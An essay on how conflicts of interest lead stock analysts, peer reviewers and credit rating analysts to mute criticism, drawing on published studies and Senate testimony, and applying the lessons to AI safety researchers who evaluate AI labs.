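Nanyang Technological University's *Talking Down the Competition* describes analysts who issued more negative forecasts for competitors of their bank's clients than for unrelated companies. They did this more when high uncertainty made it hard for the competitors to detect their motives. So a harsh critic isn't necessarily independent. Someone who hopes to work with one AI lab might be too gentle with it and too hard on its rivals.

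Knowledgeable readers can restrain the bias. Mola and Guidolin studied analysts whose employers also ran mutual funds, and found that they rated the stocks those funds held too favorably. The bias was smaller when many other institutional investors also held the stock, presumably because those investors would notice it. But from 1999 to 2001, star analysts, despite their reputations, were the most optimistic about their own firms' holdings.

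Some parts of a safety claim are also easier to check than others. OpenAI's reported 91.5% refusal rate for hacking requests is a little like an earnings forecast, because another tester with enough access could repeat the measurement. The judgement that Astra's safeguards reduce the risk enough for release is more like a stock recommendation. If evaluators behave like the lending banks' analysts, their test results will be more trustworthy than their overall verdicts. An evaluator could then have an excellent record on measurements but be too generous in interpreting them.

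### Telling strategy from sincerity

Analysts who are too positive may believe what they write. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?*, tested this by comparing analysts' recommendations with their earnings forecasts. Company managers want high recommendations, but shortly before they announce earnings they want low forecasts that the company can beat. An analyst trying to please managers should therefore be optimistic in her recommendation and pessimistic in her forecast, while one who sincerely overrates the company should be optimistic in both.

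Suppose most analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share. An analyst who sincerely admires the company recommends buying and forecasts $1.05. A strategic analyst also recommends buying but forecasts $0.97. Her recommendation pleases the company's managers, and if the company then earns $1.00, they can also announce that they beat her forecast.

If the analysts with the most positive recommendations make the most negative forecasts, sincere optimism can't explain it. Finding that recommendations and forecasts rise together is only weak evidence of sincerity, because an analyst who exaggerates to please managers might also like the company enough to make both high.

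Malmendier and Shanthikumar applied the test to 2,514 securities between February 1994 and December 2002. They classed analysts as affiliated if their employers had underwritten the company's shares, and as unaffiliated otherwise. Among affiliated analysts, those with the most positive recommendations did make the most negative forecasts. Among unaffiliated analysts, the relationship was slightly positive and not statistically significant. Affiliated analysts were also more likely to forecast below the actual result in their last forecast before the announcement.

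They then looked for strategic distortion in individual analysts. Even among unaffiliated analysts, between 44% and 76% showed strong signs of it, depending on the measure. This is consistent with the weak average result because analysts differed widely. Those who distorted their reports also tended to keep doing so, so a reader could learn from an analyst's past reports how far to trust her next one.

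The low forecasts slightly complicate the finding about lending banks, because affiliated analysts distorted even earnings forecasts, which are easy to check. But a forecast a few cents too low does little harm to an analyst's reputation, and managers are grateful for it. Checking seems to limit how far people distort a number rather than prevent them from doing it.

"Strategic" also covers more than muting criticism. An analyst may recommend a stock too highly because her employer wants small investors to buy it, whatever the company's managers think of her. Her low forecasts are better evidence than her high recommendations that she wants to please managers. Small investors tended to buy after any forecast update, even bad news, so she didn't need to lower her forecast to attract them.

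Large investors discounted the inflated recommendations when they traded, but small investors took them at face value. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?*, found that recommendations were more positive when the analyst's employer had bigger conflicts of interest, and that the market as a whole discounted them accordingly. A market price can be roughly right even if many people misread the reports, because the best-informed investors trade the most money. Public debate about AI safety has no similar way to give the best-informed readers more weight.

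### Other reasons for optimism

Published stock analysis is positive partly because of which analysts choose to write. Suppose ten analysts honestly value a company at $10 to $19 a share, in steps of a dollar. If the four most pessimistic decide not to cover it, the average published valuation is $16.50 instead of $14.50, even though every published valuation is honest. Companies may add to the effect. "Companies tend to choose analysts who like them", the finance professor Ohad Kadan said in *Has New York State Attorney General Eliot put the fear of prosecution* (2004).

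Selection probably explains part of the 4% figure. It doesn't explain why affiliated analysts with the highest recommendations made the lowest forecasts, since sincere enthusiasts would have raised both. Selection can also hide muting. An analyst who drops a company to avoid publishing a "sell" and losing her access is also withholding criticism, but the data on recommendations don't show it.

Investment-banking fees are another reason, and they overlap with expected collaboration, since an analyst's employer may soften criticism to win a company's future business. Before a 2003 legal settlement between regulators and a group of banks, affiliated analysts' recommendations were 21% more optimistic than unaffiliated analysts'. Afterwards the difference was 13%, according to Kadan's study. But such ties are too rare to explain the general optimism. In a sample that *Broker Trading Volume* cites,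 an analyst's employer had an underwriting relationship with the companies behind only 3% of the stocks she covered.

Trading commissions affect almost every analyst. Any client can act on a "buy", while a "sell" is mainly useful to those who already own the share, because betting against a share is expensive and many funds can't do it. Positive research should therefore produce more trades. *Broker Trading Volume* confirmed this with data from 2011 to 2015. Moving a forecast from the lower to the upper quartile of optimism raised the broker's share of trading in that stock by 1.1% of its average level, so a broker that normally handled 10% of the trading would handle about 10.11%. The same move in accuracy raised the share by 1.3%. Optimism therefore helped an analyst's employer almost as much as accuracy did, and probably took less work.

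Analysts apparently understood this. Those whose optimism had brought in more trades one year became more optimistic the next, and those who generated little trading were more likely to move to a smaller or less prestigious firm. This optimism is strategic, but it isn't muting, because the reward comes from clients' trades and not from the company's managers. European rules that make fund managers pay for research separately from trading weaken this motive.

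Employers' investments also matter. Mola and Guidolin found that analysts were 16% more likely to upgrade a stock to "strong buy" if their firm's mutual funds held it. AI experts who own shares in a lab are in a similar position.

Analysts have many motives for avoiding "sell" ratings, so the scarcity of these ratings greatly overstates how much criticism analysts withhold to keep their access. Comparisons between analysts are more informative. Analysts downgraded less after receiving favours or seeing colleagues punished, and they were more favourable to banks that could invite their employers into deals. Trading commissions don't easily explain either pattern, because a broker earns commissions on a stock whether or not the company's managers do favours for analysts.

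## Favours between peers: reviewers, authors and citations

Scientists take turns judging each other's work, whereas an executive can do favours for a stock analyst but never has to publish a rating of her. In peer review, a journal editor asks a few specialists to list a paper's faults and recommend whether to publish it. The specialists write papers too, so a reviewer often has her own work reviewed soon afterwards, and someone whose paper she rejects may later judge her grant application.

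The hope of a favour in return gives reviewers a reason to be kind, but authors often don't know who reviewed their paper. In single-blind review, the reviewer knows who the author is, but the author doesn't know who the reviewer is. In double-blind review, neither is supposed to know. Some journals publish signed reviews, so everyone knows. A reviewer who wants a favour needs the author to find out who wrote the review, so comparing these systems helps to separate favours from other reasons for a kind review.

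### What reviewers repay

An author who never learns who reviewed her paper can still pass on the treatment she received, by reviewing another author's paper just as well or as badly. Whether this helps science depends on how she was treated.

Suppose that careful reviewers reach the right verdict 95% of the time and careless ones 50% of the time, and that a journal accepts a quarter of the papers it receives. If scientists review carefully only after their own papers are accepted, three quarters of them will review carelessly, including many whose papers deserved rejection, and about 61% of verdicts will be right. If half of them were careful regardless of what happened to their own papers, 72.5% of verdicts would be right.

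Now suppose that scientists review carefully whenever the last verdict on their own paper was correct, even if it was a rejection. The share of careful reviewers, c, settles where

c = 0.95c + 0.5(1 − c)

This gives a c of about 0.91, and 91% of verdicts are right. Reciprocity therefore improves reviewing if scientists repay fair reviews, but can damage it if they repay acceptances. The damage is worst when journals accept few papers. At a journal that accepted three quarters of papers, scientists who repaid only acceptances would still get 84% of verdicts right.

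### Kinder to closer colleagues

Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, studied 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE in 2011 and 2012. They used co-authorship to measure how close each reviewer was to a manuscript's authors. A co-author was one step away, a co-author's co-author two, and anyone else three or more. They scored the reviewers' recommendations from 1 for "reject" to 4 for "accept".

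Reviewers favoured closer authors by about 0.11 points per step of closeness. This estimate comes from comparing reviewers of the same manuscript, so it can't result from editors sending better manuscripts to closer reviewers. Without that comparison, the estimate was about twice as large. The difference matters most for rejections, which, in the team's model, co-authors recommended about 7% of the time and the most distant reviewers about 20%. But closeness and the reviewers' prominence together explained less than 1% of the variation in scores for the same manuscript.

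Reviewers close to an author may have been doing favours, or may have shared the author's taste in what makes research important. Teplitskiy and colleagues think a third explanation matters more: scientists who work together tend to belong to the same school of thought and agree about what counts as good science. Some neuroscientists, for example, think that studying single neurons misses how networks behave, and others doubt that results from mice apply to people. A reviewer with such doubts can honestly find a serious fault where the author's close colleagues see none.

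PLOS ONE is a good place to test for favouritism among reviewers. It asks them to judge only whether the science is valid, which should leave less room for differences in taste. It also accepts about 70% of submissions, and accepting one paper doesn't take a place from another, so a favour matters less there than at a journal that rejects almost everyone. Yet reviewers disagreed about as much as at ordinary journals, and they still preferred the work of people close to them.

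Co-authors scored a manuscript 0.14 points higher than co-authors' co-authors did, and the latter scored it 0.09 points higher than more distant reviewers did. The two gaps were statistically indistinguishable. If reviewers were just helping their friends, scores should drop sharply beyond direct co-authors, because the other reviewers have little to gain. The scores fell more gradually, as would be expected if the preference came from shared views.

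This argument works better against loyalty to past collaborators than against muting, which depends on future ones. A reviewer may be fairly likely to work with a co-author's co-author in future, and she may not want to upset the person they both know. But PLOS ONE used single-blind review, so she couldn't count on the author learning that she had been kind, which is probably a better reason to doubt that she expected a favour in return.

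PLOS ONE let authors suggest reviewers until 2014, and authors had nominated more than half of the co-authors who reviewed their manuscripts. Some of the favourable reviews may therefore come from authors choosing people they expected to like their work. The data also can't show whether close reviewers were too lenient or distant ones too harsh.

*Clubs and Networks in Economic Reviewing* (Carrell, Figlio and Lusher, 2023) found a sharper drop among economists. It examined nearly 8,000 submissions to the Journal of Human Resources, which accepts only 6.2%. Reviewers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a paper by a direct co-author than one by somebody at least four steps away in the co-authorship network. Beyond direct co-authors, distance made little difference. This looks more like favouritism, and publication in such a selective journal is a bigger favour. But reviewers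 rarely judged their own co-authors, so the estimate depends on few cases. Reviewers were also 6.2 percentage points more likely to recommend papers by authors from their own PhD programme, who might be old friends or just have learned the same methods.

Carrell and colleagues also looked at how often other researchers cited the papers that the journal published. If editors and reviewers favour colleagues because they know whose work is good, the papers they favour should be well cited. Papers by authors close to the editor received fewer citations than others the same editor accepted, which suggests that editors had let weaker papers through. Papers by authors close to the reviewers received slightly more, so reviewers may have known whose work was good, though this result was only marginally significant. Citations are a crude measure of quality, however, and well-connected authors may get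 some of theirs from friends.

### Citations as payment

Being cited helps a scientist get hired and promoted, so authors can do a reviewer a small favour by citing her. In *Cite-seeing and Reviewing*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) tested whether being cited makes reviewers favour a paper, using two conferences, one on machine learning and one on economics and computation. They compared reviewers whose work a paper cited with that paper's other reviewers, allowing for differences in expertise, seniority and interest in the topic.

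Reviewers gave higher scores to papers that cited them. The difference was 0.23 points on a five-point scale at the economics conference and, depending on the method, 0.16 or 0.42 points on a six-point scale at the machine learning conference. On average, one extra point from one reviewer moved a paper up the rankings by 11%.

Both conferences used double-blind review, so reviewers had little reason to expect gratitude from the authors. But reviewers cited in a paper could expect another published citation if it was accepted. They may also have warmed to people who found their work useful, without noticing that this affected their scores.

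Signed reviews make it easier to trade favours. Barnett (2025), in *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?*, analysed 37,332 reviews at four journals. These journals put articles online before review, then publish the signed reviews and every revised version. Reviewers choose "approved", "approved with reservations" or "not approved". Barnett compared reviewers of the same version of an article.

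In the first round, reviewers cited in an article approved it 46% of the time, compared with 51% for other reviewers, a difference that could easily be chance. In later rounds, cited reviewers approved 60% of the time and the others 48%. A shared school of thought doesn't explain the later gap very well, because like-minded reviewers should have been kinder from the start. By the later rounds, the authors knew the reviewers' names and could cite them on purpose. But articles that need a second round are more likely to have problems or to divide reviewers, so the rounds aren't perfectly comparable.

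Some reviewers suggested citing their own papers. In later rounds, these reviewers approved the article 14% of the time, compared with 51% for those who didn't. Reviewers who suggested other people's papers approved almost as rarely, 17% of the time, and many of them probably thought the article had missed something important. Their similar rate makes the 14% figure weaker evidence that reviewers were threatening to withhold approval until they were cited.

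Reviewers who suggested other people's papers were more likely to choose "not approved", while those who suggested their own were not. Barnett thinks this second group may have wanted to give authors a chance to revise the article and add the citation.

He also looked at 441 cases in which the first version of a paper didn't cite a reviewer's work and the reviewer suggested citing it. Reviewers approved 92% of the next versions that cited their work and 76% of those that didn't.

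This comparison is weaker than the others because Barnett hadn't planned it and didn't match reviewers of the same article. One of the study's reviewers objected that authors who ignore a request for a citation may ignore all the other suggestions too. Barnett replied that stubborn authors receive as many requests as compliant ones, so they could only make the association look weaker. That doesn't really answer the objection, because a reviewer may withhold approval over a statistical error that the same author also left in. The difference between 76% and 92% could therefore overstate the citation's effect on approval.

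Another reviewer pointed out that much of the effect depends on how one counts "approved with reservations". The percentages above count it as falling short of approval. If it counts as acceptance, reviewers cited in later rounds had only 1.12 times the odds of accepting, compared with 1.61 times under the stricter definition, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. A citation may therefore lead a reviewer to drop her reservations without leading her to accept an article she would otherwise reject. The study provides little evidence about rejections, though, since only 8% of reviews recommended one. Dropping reservations would still mute some criticism.

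### Disagreement in print

At most journals, only the authors and the editor see a review, but anyone can read criticism in a published paper, including the colleague whose work it criticises. Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl (2015), in *The incidence and role of negative citations in science*, looked for such criticism in ten years of the Journal of Immunology. Immunologists sorted 15,000 citations by hand, marking those that disputed earlier work or reported results inconsistent with it. A program trained on these examples then classified 2.4% of all 762,355 citations as negative.

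Catalini and colleagues found that negative citations in a paper's first five years were more likely to come from its authors' co-authors, and from those co-authors' own co-authors. These people are more likely to read the paper closely and to know enough to find fault with it. The finding counts against the idea that scientists mostly hold back to protect their collaborations, because co-authors would then criticise each other least.

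Criticism was less likely to come from scientists who worked within 150 miles of the authors. In Georgia Tech's *Assessing the Role of Negative Citations in Science*, Oettl suggested that "you don't want to criticize someone you may run into on campus". He also suggested that neighbours may raise objections face to face instead. In that case the criticism reaches the author but not her readers, as when a stock analyst is franker on the phone than in her reports. Neighbours who have never collaborated may also mostly work on different subjects and so have little to say about each other's papers.

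Scientists could produce more negative citations of close colleagues simply by citing them more, so the finding about co-authors doesn't prove that they are especially frank. *Citation proximus* (2025) reports that scientists are more likely to cite people close to them in the collaboration network, even when the papers' subjects are equally similar. To judge muting, we need to know how much of their writing about close colleagues is critical.

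Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, report on citations in 1,746 papers from language-AI conferences. About 21% of the citations supported the earlier work, 19% contrasted with it, and the rest just mentioned it. The "contrasting" category is broad and includes beating a rival method, which partly explains why its share is so much higher than in immunology. Of the supporting citations, 9.8% went to work by the citing authors or their direct collaborators, compared with 7.3% of the contrasting ones.

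These figures imply that roughly 17% of citations within this inner circle were contrasting and about 26% were supportive, compared with 19% and 21% outside it. So researchers seem to have praised their own circle noticeably more and criticised it only slightly less. The estimate is rough, because Liu and colleagues could trace connections for only about a quarter of the citations. It also includes self-citations, which are presumably fairly favourable.

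Liu and colleagues also had six AI models rewrite the citation sentences without seeing the originals. Only 11% to 17% of the models' sentences were contrasting, even though the models hardly ever cited the authors' collaborators. If researchers let such models draft their papers, published criticism could become milder even if nobody worried about future collaboration. Studies of muting in recent papers will have to allow for this.

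Critics can also write to the journal that published a paper. *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2024) examined over 3,000 such letters in prominent journals. It found no sign that a letter reduced the paper's later citations or harmed its authors' careers, and few researchers cited the letters themselves. Because b in the critic's rule is therefore low, a scientist might reasonably decide that writing a letter isn't worth even a small risk to a friendship.

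Critics showed little sign of sparing powerful people. Papers from prestigious institutions were about as likely as others to attract a letter, and in two of the journals, papers with senior first authors were more likely to attract one. But journal editors choose which letters to publish, and nobody knows how many critics decided not to write.

### Favour, shared outlook or better knowledge

A reviewer may be kind to a colleague's paper as a favour, because they share its outlook, or because they know the work unusually well. These reasons overlap in practice, since collaborators often think alike and read each other's papers, but they lead to different predictions.

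| Reason for the kind review | If the author can't find out who wrote it | For a stranger who uses the same methods | For a colleague's flawed paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope of a favour in return | Less kind | No kinder than usual | Still kind |
| Shared school of thought | Just as kind | Just as kind | Kind if the school accepts the flawed method |
| Better knowledge | Just as kind | Depends on how well she knows the work | Harsher |

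Knowing the work better should make a reviewer more accurate, but not necessarily kinder. Suppose one paper deserves a score of 4 and another deserves 1. A reviewer who knows the work well might give them 3.8 and 1.2, while one who finds it hard to follow gives both 2.5. Both reviewers' scores average 2.5. The favouritism at PLOS ONE was a difference in averages, so knowledge could explain it only if reviewers who didn't know the work tended to be too harsh. This is possible, because someone who can't follow a method may assume the worst. Knowledge fits well with the finding that the immunologists' co-authors were especially likely to criticise them in print.

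A shared outlook is the most likely main explanation for the PLOS ONE results, because the authors didn't know who the reviewers were, and reviewers became gradually less kind the more distant they were from the authors. The later rounds in Barnett's study look more like an exchange of favours, though a reviewer might have been thanking the authors for a citation already in the article rather than muting criticism. None of these studies recorded what reviewers hoped for or what they would have said in private.

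Barring an author's co-authors from reviewing removes the people with the most obvious reason to do favours. But it also removes some of the people who know the work best, and it leaves many reviewers who share the author's assumptions. Teplitskiy and colleagues recommend also recruiting reviewers from different professional networks.

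## Future employers and house norms: credit rating agencies

A credit rating analyst may hope for a well-paid job at the company she is judging, whereas peer reviewers mostly hope for small favours from their equals. Colleagues and managers also review her rating before anyone outside the agency sees it, and they may have their own reasons to discourage criticism.

A credit rating predicts how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Companies and governments borrow by selling bonds, and investors use ratings to compare them. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue about 98% of ratings by some accounts, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report of a US Senate investigation. The scale has about 20 steps, called notches, from AAA for the safest bonds down to D for a borrower in default. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are "investment grade". US regulations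 limited certain institutions to these bonds, so a company rated BBB− could lose many potential lenders if its rating fell by one notch.

The seller of a bond usually pays for its rating, an arrangement called issuer-pays. The Senate investigators compared this to a house sale in which the seller hires the appraiser on the buyer's behalf. Sellers can also look for the agency that will give them the highest rating, a practice called "ratings shopping".

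To rate an ordinary company, a small team of analysts meets its managers, reviews information about the company and proposes a rating to a committee, which votes on it. The agency tells the company the result and the reasons before it tells the public, as Fracassi, Petry and Tate (2016) explain in *Does rating analyst subjectivity affect corporate debt pricing?* The vote ought to limit the influence of any one analyst, but the committee probably depends a lot on what the team chooses to tell it.

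Much of the evidence comes from structured finance, in which a bank buys a pool of loans, such as mortgages, and sells claims on the repayments. The bank divides these claims into tranches, which are paid in order. If a pool is due to pay $100 million and the top tranche is owed the first $80 million, the owners of that tranche lose money only if more than $20 million goes unpaid. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is a pool of securities like these.

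Richard Michalek, a lawyer who worked on such deals at Moody's from 1999 to 2007, described the process to the Senate in *Statement of Richard Michalek* (2010). A bank first asked a manager informally whether Moody's could rate its proposal. A mathematical analyst then checked the bank's model of the deal, while a lawyer checked that the contracts matched the model. Before the bank agreed a price with investors, a rating committee met to confirm that Moody's could give the rating the bank had requested. A final committee authorised the rating once the price was settled. An analyst who raised a problem late could hold up the sale, and the bank would know which analyst had caused the delay.

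### The agency's fees

An agency that rates one of a bank's deals usually hopes to rate the next one, so it has a reason to be lenient whatever its analysts want for themselves. S&P rated companies more favourably after it switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974, according to a 2012 study by Jiang, Stanford and Xie cited in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*.

Structured finance was Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008, and structured securities defaulted unusually often for their grade. Bonds issued by public bodies earned Moody's the least and defaulted much less, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*. But structured securities were also newer and more complicated, so fees may not be the only reason for the difference in defaults.

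Some managers discussed the problem openly in emails. In 2004, S&P's managers planned a meeting about changing the criteria for certain CDOs "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". According to a 2006 email among the U.S. Senate exhibits, S&P's ratings could come out five notches below Moody's, which would "kill" S&P's business in home-loan securities. In October 2007, when Moody's was downgrading CDOs daily, the managers of its CDO group were asked by email whether they should worry that their share of deals had dropped to 94%.

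The fees a client pays a rating agency could bias a rating even if the analyst had no interest in ever working for that client. To measure the effect of analysts' hopes of joining a client, researchers have to compare analysts whose agencies all depend on similar fees.

### The analyst's next job

Rating analysts often leave to work for firms they have rated. This movement of staff between evaluators and the organisations they evaluate is called the revolving door. It gives analysts a career concern, an incentive created by the effect of their present work on their future jobs. Former congressman Barney Frank, whom ProMarket quotes, thought it was against human nature to criticise a company and then hope to be hired by it.

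Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, tested whether analysts inflate their ratings of future employers. They used other agencies' ratings of the same firms as a benchmark for how an analyst would have rated them without the prospect of a job there. Suppose a Moody's analyst normally rates a company 0.2 notches higher than S&P does, and the gap grows to 0.7 notches shortly before she leaves to join the company. The estimated inflation is the 0.5-notch increase. If the company's finances had improved, S&P should have raised its rating too.

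Analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they changed jobs. Cornaggia and colleagues found no evidence that the same analysts inflated the ratings of other firms, so general optimism doesn't explain the result. The inflated ratings also became less informative, judging by market measures of those firms' credit, so the analysts don't seem to have spotted hidden strengths in their future employers.

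The analysts may still have believed their ratings, since someone who comes to admire a company might both overrate it and want to work there. The study also measures rating inflation only among analysts who got the job. If others inflated ratings for a company that never hired them, the practice is more common than the study suggests.

The hope of a new job can also improve an analyst's work. Kempf (2015), in *The Job Rating Game*, followed 229 Moody's analysts who rated structured securities between 2000 and 2010. She measured a rating's accuracy by how much Moody's later corrected it. A separate team generally made the corrections, so analysts couldn't hide their mistakes by leaving old ratings unchanged.

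Analysts who later joined investment banks were more accurate than colleagues who rated similar securities at the same time. In the raw data, their ratings needed about 0.4 notches less correction. But they did no better than their colleagues on securities that their future employers had underwritten, which made up less than 7% of the securities they rated.

Kempf compared each analyst's accuracy at different times to check whether banks were just hiring clever people who would have been accurate anyway. Those who left improved suddenly in their last year at Moody's, however long they had worked there. Analysts in general also became more accurate when banks had more jobs to offer.

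Kempf's model shows why this might happen. An analyst chooses her effort, e, which is also her chance of getting a rating right. This effort costs her e²/2a, where a is her ability. The agency pays her w if she gets the rating right. She may also enter a lottery for a bank job, with a chance p of winning, and the job is worth e·W to her because hard work has made her more expert. Her best level of effort is then

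e = w·a without the lottery, and e = (w + p·W)·a with it

If a = 0.5, w = 1, W = 2 and p = 0.25, the prospect of the job raises the analyst's accuracy from 50% to 75%. The model also includes a fixed cost of changing careers, so only the more able analysts try.

In a later version of the study, with 245 analysts, Kempf estimated that an analyst one standard deviation more accurate than her peers was 5.5 percentage points more likely to join a prestigious underwriting bank, a relative increase of 78%. General optimism made no difference to her prospects, but a bank was more likely to hire her if she was optimistic about its deals.

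Both studies can be right because almost every rating can show an analyst's skill to employers in general, but only a few can please one particular employer. Suppose she rates 100 deals, including seven from the bank she hopes to join. If she gets 80% of the others right and only half of those seven, her overall accuracy is still 77.9%. Other employers would hardly notice the difference, but the bank might well notice how she had treated its deals.

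The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the three agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown" of 2008. Kempf concluded in a 2015 paper that the revolving door was unlikely to have been a major cause of the bad ratings, and that restricting it might make ratings worse by giving analysts less reason to work hard. That seems fair for ratings as a whole, but it is little comfort to an investor who bought one of the seven. The balance could also be different in AI, where so few labs build frontier models that an evaluator who hopes to join one might spend most of her time, rather than 7% of it, judging possible employers.

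Banks may also want an analyst's skill for reasons that don't help investors. According to *Revolving Rating Analysts and Ratings of Mortgage-Backed and Asset-Backed Securities*, issuers that employed more former rating analysts were more likely to get inflated ratings on their new securities. The effect was larger for complex deals and when the former analysts were more senior. The former analysts may have known how to design a security that would score well, in which case nobody at the agency had to hold back criticism. Investors failed to see through the inflation, at least for AAA securities.

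### What the agency rewarded

Analysts who stay at an agency also have careers to think about. *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* (Kisgen, Nickerson and colleagues, 2018) uses over 40,000 Moody's reports to trace the promotions and departures of 177 analysts who rated company bonds between 2002 and 2011.

The study measured accuracy in three ways, including whether S&P later moved its own rating towards the analyst's. It counted an analyst as pessimistic if she often downgraded companies when S&P didn't, or if she mostly rated companies lower than a statistical model predicted from their finances. A rise of one standard deviation in accuracy made a good career outcome 35% to 66% more likely. The same rise in pessimism made one about 30% less likely. Optimism had no clear effect.

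The penalty for pessimism remained when Kisgen and colleagues took accuracy into account, so inaccuracy doesn't explain why pessimists did badly. In a 2016 draft, the researchers reported that analysts who were accurate but not overly negative were about twice as likely to get promoted.

Moody's also seems to have penalised analysts for some very informative warnings. Analysts whose downgrades preceded the largest falls in share prices were 36% to 53% less likely to have a good career outcome the following year. A large fall suggests that investors learned something important from the downgrade. Kisgen and colleagues suggest that Moody's may have preferred its analysts to release bad news gradually.

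There could be innocent reasons for this. Some contracts impose harsher terms on a company when its rating falls, so a downgrade can push it closer to default. An agency might therefore reasonably dislike analysts who downgrade too often. Promotions may also depend on things Kisgen and colleagues couldn't measure, such as writing skill or teamwork. And their results come from only one agency.

Companies that Moody's had downgraded were about 50% more likely to get a new analyst the next year. The new analysts were no more lenient than the old ones, so these changes may not have been the concessions to unhappy clients that they resemble. Moody's also tended to assign its senior analysts to large, safe companies, and may have changed a downgraded company's analyst because it no longer considered the company safe.

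Analysts' temperaments also affect ratings. Fracassi and colleagues compared analysts from the three agencies who were rating the same company in the same quarter, using 44,829 announcements from 2000 to 2011. Some analysts were consistently more optimistic than others across the companies they rated, so a mild rating may just reflect an optimistic analyst. Differences between analysts explained 27% to 30% of the variation between agencies' ratings of the same company, roughly ten times as much as differences between agencies.

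Analysts who had covered a company for longer were more optimistic about it and less accurate. Analysts who had spent longer at the agency were less optimistic and more accurate, so growing careless over a career doesn't explain the first result. Analysts who cover a company for years may come to like its managers, hope for a job there, or be reluctant to admit that an earlier rating was wrong, but the study can't separate these reasons.

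When investors priced highly rated bonds, they fully discounted the part of the rating that came from the analyst's usual optimism or pessimism, but they made no significant adjustment for lower-rated bonds.

### Who could object

Several former employees told Senate investigators what happened to people at Moody's who objected to a deal. When Michalek joined in 1999, his group had only seven lawyers, and new staff learned from demanding colleagues. According to one office story, an analyst told a client's lawyer that he was about to hear his draft land in the bin because it didn't show what had changed. The group could refuse to rate a deal if it doubted the method or the motive, and it didn't much care whether S&P was rating the same deal.

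Brian Clarkson later took charge of structured finance, and Michalek described an uncomfortable meeting with him. Clarkson said he had asked the investment banks which analysts were difficult, and that Michalek had a reputation for making "too many" comments on documents. He said clients' complaints had left him no choice but to fire another analyst, and asked Michalek to convince him not to do the same again. Michalek concluded that further complaints would probably end his career at Moody's.

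Mark Froeba, a former senior vice president, told the investigators that "the fear was real, not rare and not at all healthy". According to HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*, he also told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that bankers learned that Moody's would cooperate "whenever they complained about a particular analyst". Eric Kolchinsky, a former managing director, said staff understood that managers who lost market share would lose their jobs.

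These witnesses may have had grievances. Moody's had eliminated Michalek's position, and it suspended Kolchinsky after he warned its compliance staff about what he believed was a breach of securities law. Clarkson's account is also largely missing. He refused to talk to news organisations and was in hospital with a kidney stone when he was due to testify to the Commission, according to Truthout's *Big Profits Drove Faulty Ratings at Moody's, S&P*.

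A 2002 survey of Moody's structured finance staff supports part of their account. Most respondents agreed that the group strongly emphasized relationships with issuers and investment bankers. But most also listed high-quality ratings among its objectives, and Kolchinsky himself believed that the vast majority of Moody's analysts were honest.

Some analysts raised few objections because they weren't equipped to find the problems. As Moody's took on more deals, it increasingly assigned one person to each instead of two. Michalek wrote that mathematical analysts who worked without a lawyer made few or no comments on the contracts. Those who did raise an important point could suddenly be on the phone with a partner at a major law firm. An analyst who notices a flaw but dreads that call might be muted, unlike one who misses the flaw.

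Emails from S&P show what staff thought in private. In September 2006, an employee wrote that the head of the team that monitored existing ratings estimated losses as high as about 50% in some loan data. The employee wanted to publish a commentary with the figures, but thought it was "maybe too much of a powder keg".

The agencies criticised the mortgage market in public. Moody's published warnings from 2003, and in 2005 S&P asked in a report who would get hurt when house prices stopped rising. Yet *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* found that both kept giving inflated ratings to mortgage securities until July 2007. Bad models and a shortage of staff were partly responsible. But muting would also produce this pattern, because a low rating can lose an agency a deal, while a general warning about housing offends no particular client.

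Most of the pressure in these agencies was commercial, because agencies wanted fees and analysts wanted better-paid jobs. Managers and colleagues enforced the norms against objecting, but the norms came largely from clients' complaints and market-share targets. The clearest candidate for an effect of collegiality is the optimism of analysts who had covered the same company for years, though that may also be partly commercial. Within Michalek's original group, collegiality seems to have encouraged criticism, because his colleagues admired thoroughness and taught it to newcomers.

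Since the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 has required agencies to disclose when an analyst joins a firm she helped rate. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, also examines the agencies every year. Its public reports must summarise the essential findings, the agencies' responses to any material deficiencies and whether they have acted on earlier recommendations (SEC, 2025). The newest report dates from April 2026, according to the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*. Sidley's *U.S. SEC Office of Credit Ratings Publishes Annual Staff Report* (2024) noted that the February 2024 report continued to focus on conflicts of interest, on qualitative adjustments, which rest on analysts' judgement, and on the agencies' records of those adjustments. Examiners would struggle without these records to tell whether an analyst had made an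 adjustment honestly or as a favour.

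## Jobs, grants and reputation among AI safety researchers

An AI safety researcher who criticises a lab may be criticising a future employer, as credit rating analysts sometimes do. But nobody has kept long-term records of AI researchers' opinions of labs to compare with what the researchers stood to gain.

Most of the evidence is testimony, much of it from two web forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Many AI safety researchers and funders come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers.

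### Why critics may go unrewarded

In 2024 the writer Akash argued on LessWrong that criticism of labs is an "under-incentivized public good". He suspected that people could do a lot of good by evaluating labs' plans, objecting to broken commitments, and telling journalists and policymakers about their concerns. But he thought they had little to gain from it and a lot to lose.

Many newcomers to AI safety hope to work at a lab, because labs pay well and offer prestige and a chance to influence the technology directly. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) includes a remark that most of the field's fellowships act as internship programmes for the labs. Newcomers believe that a reputation for criticising labs would stop them from being hired there, and Akash thought they were right. Strong criticism would then come almost entirely from people who have given up on working at a lab.

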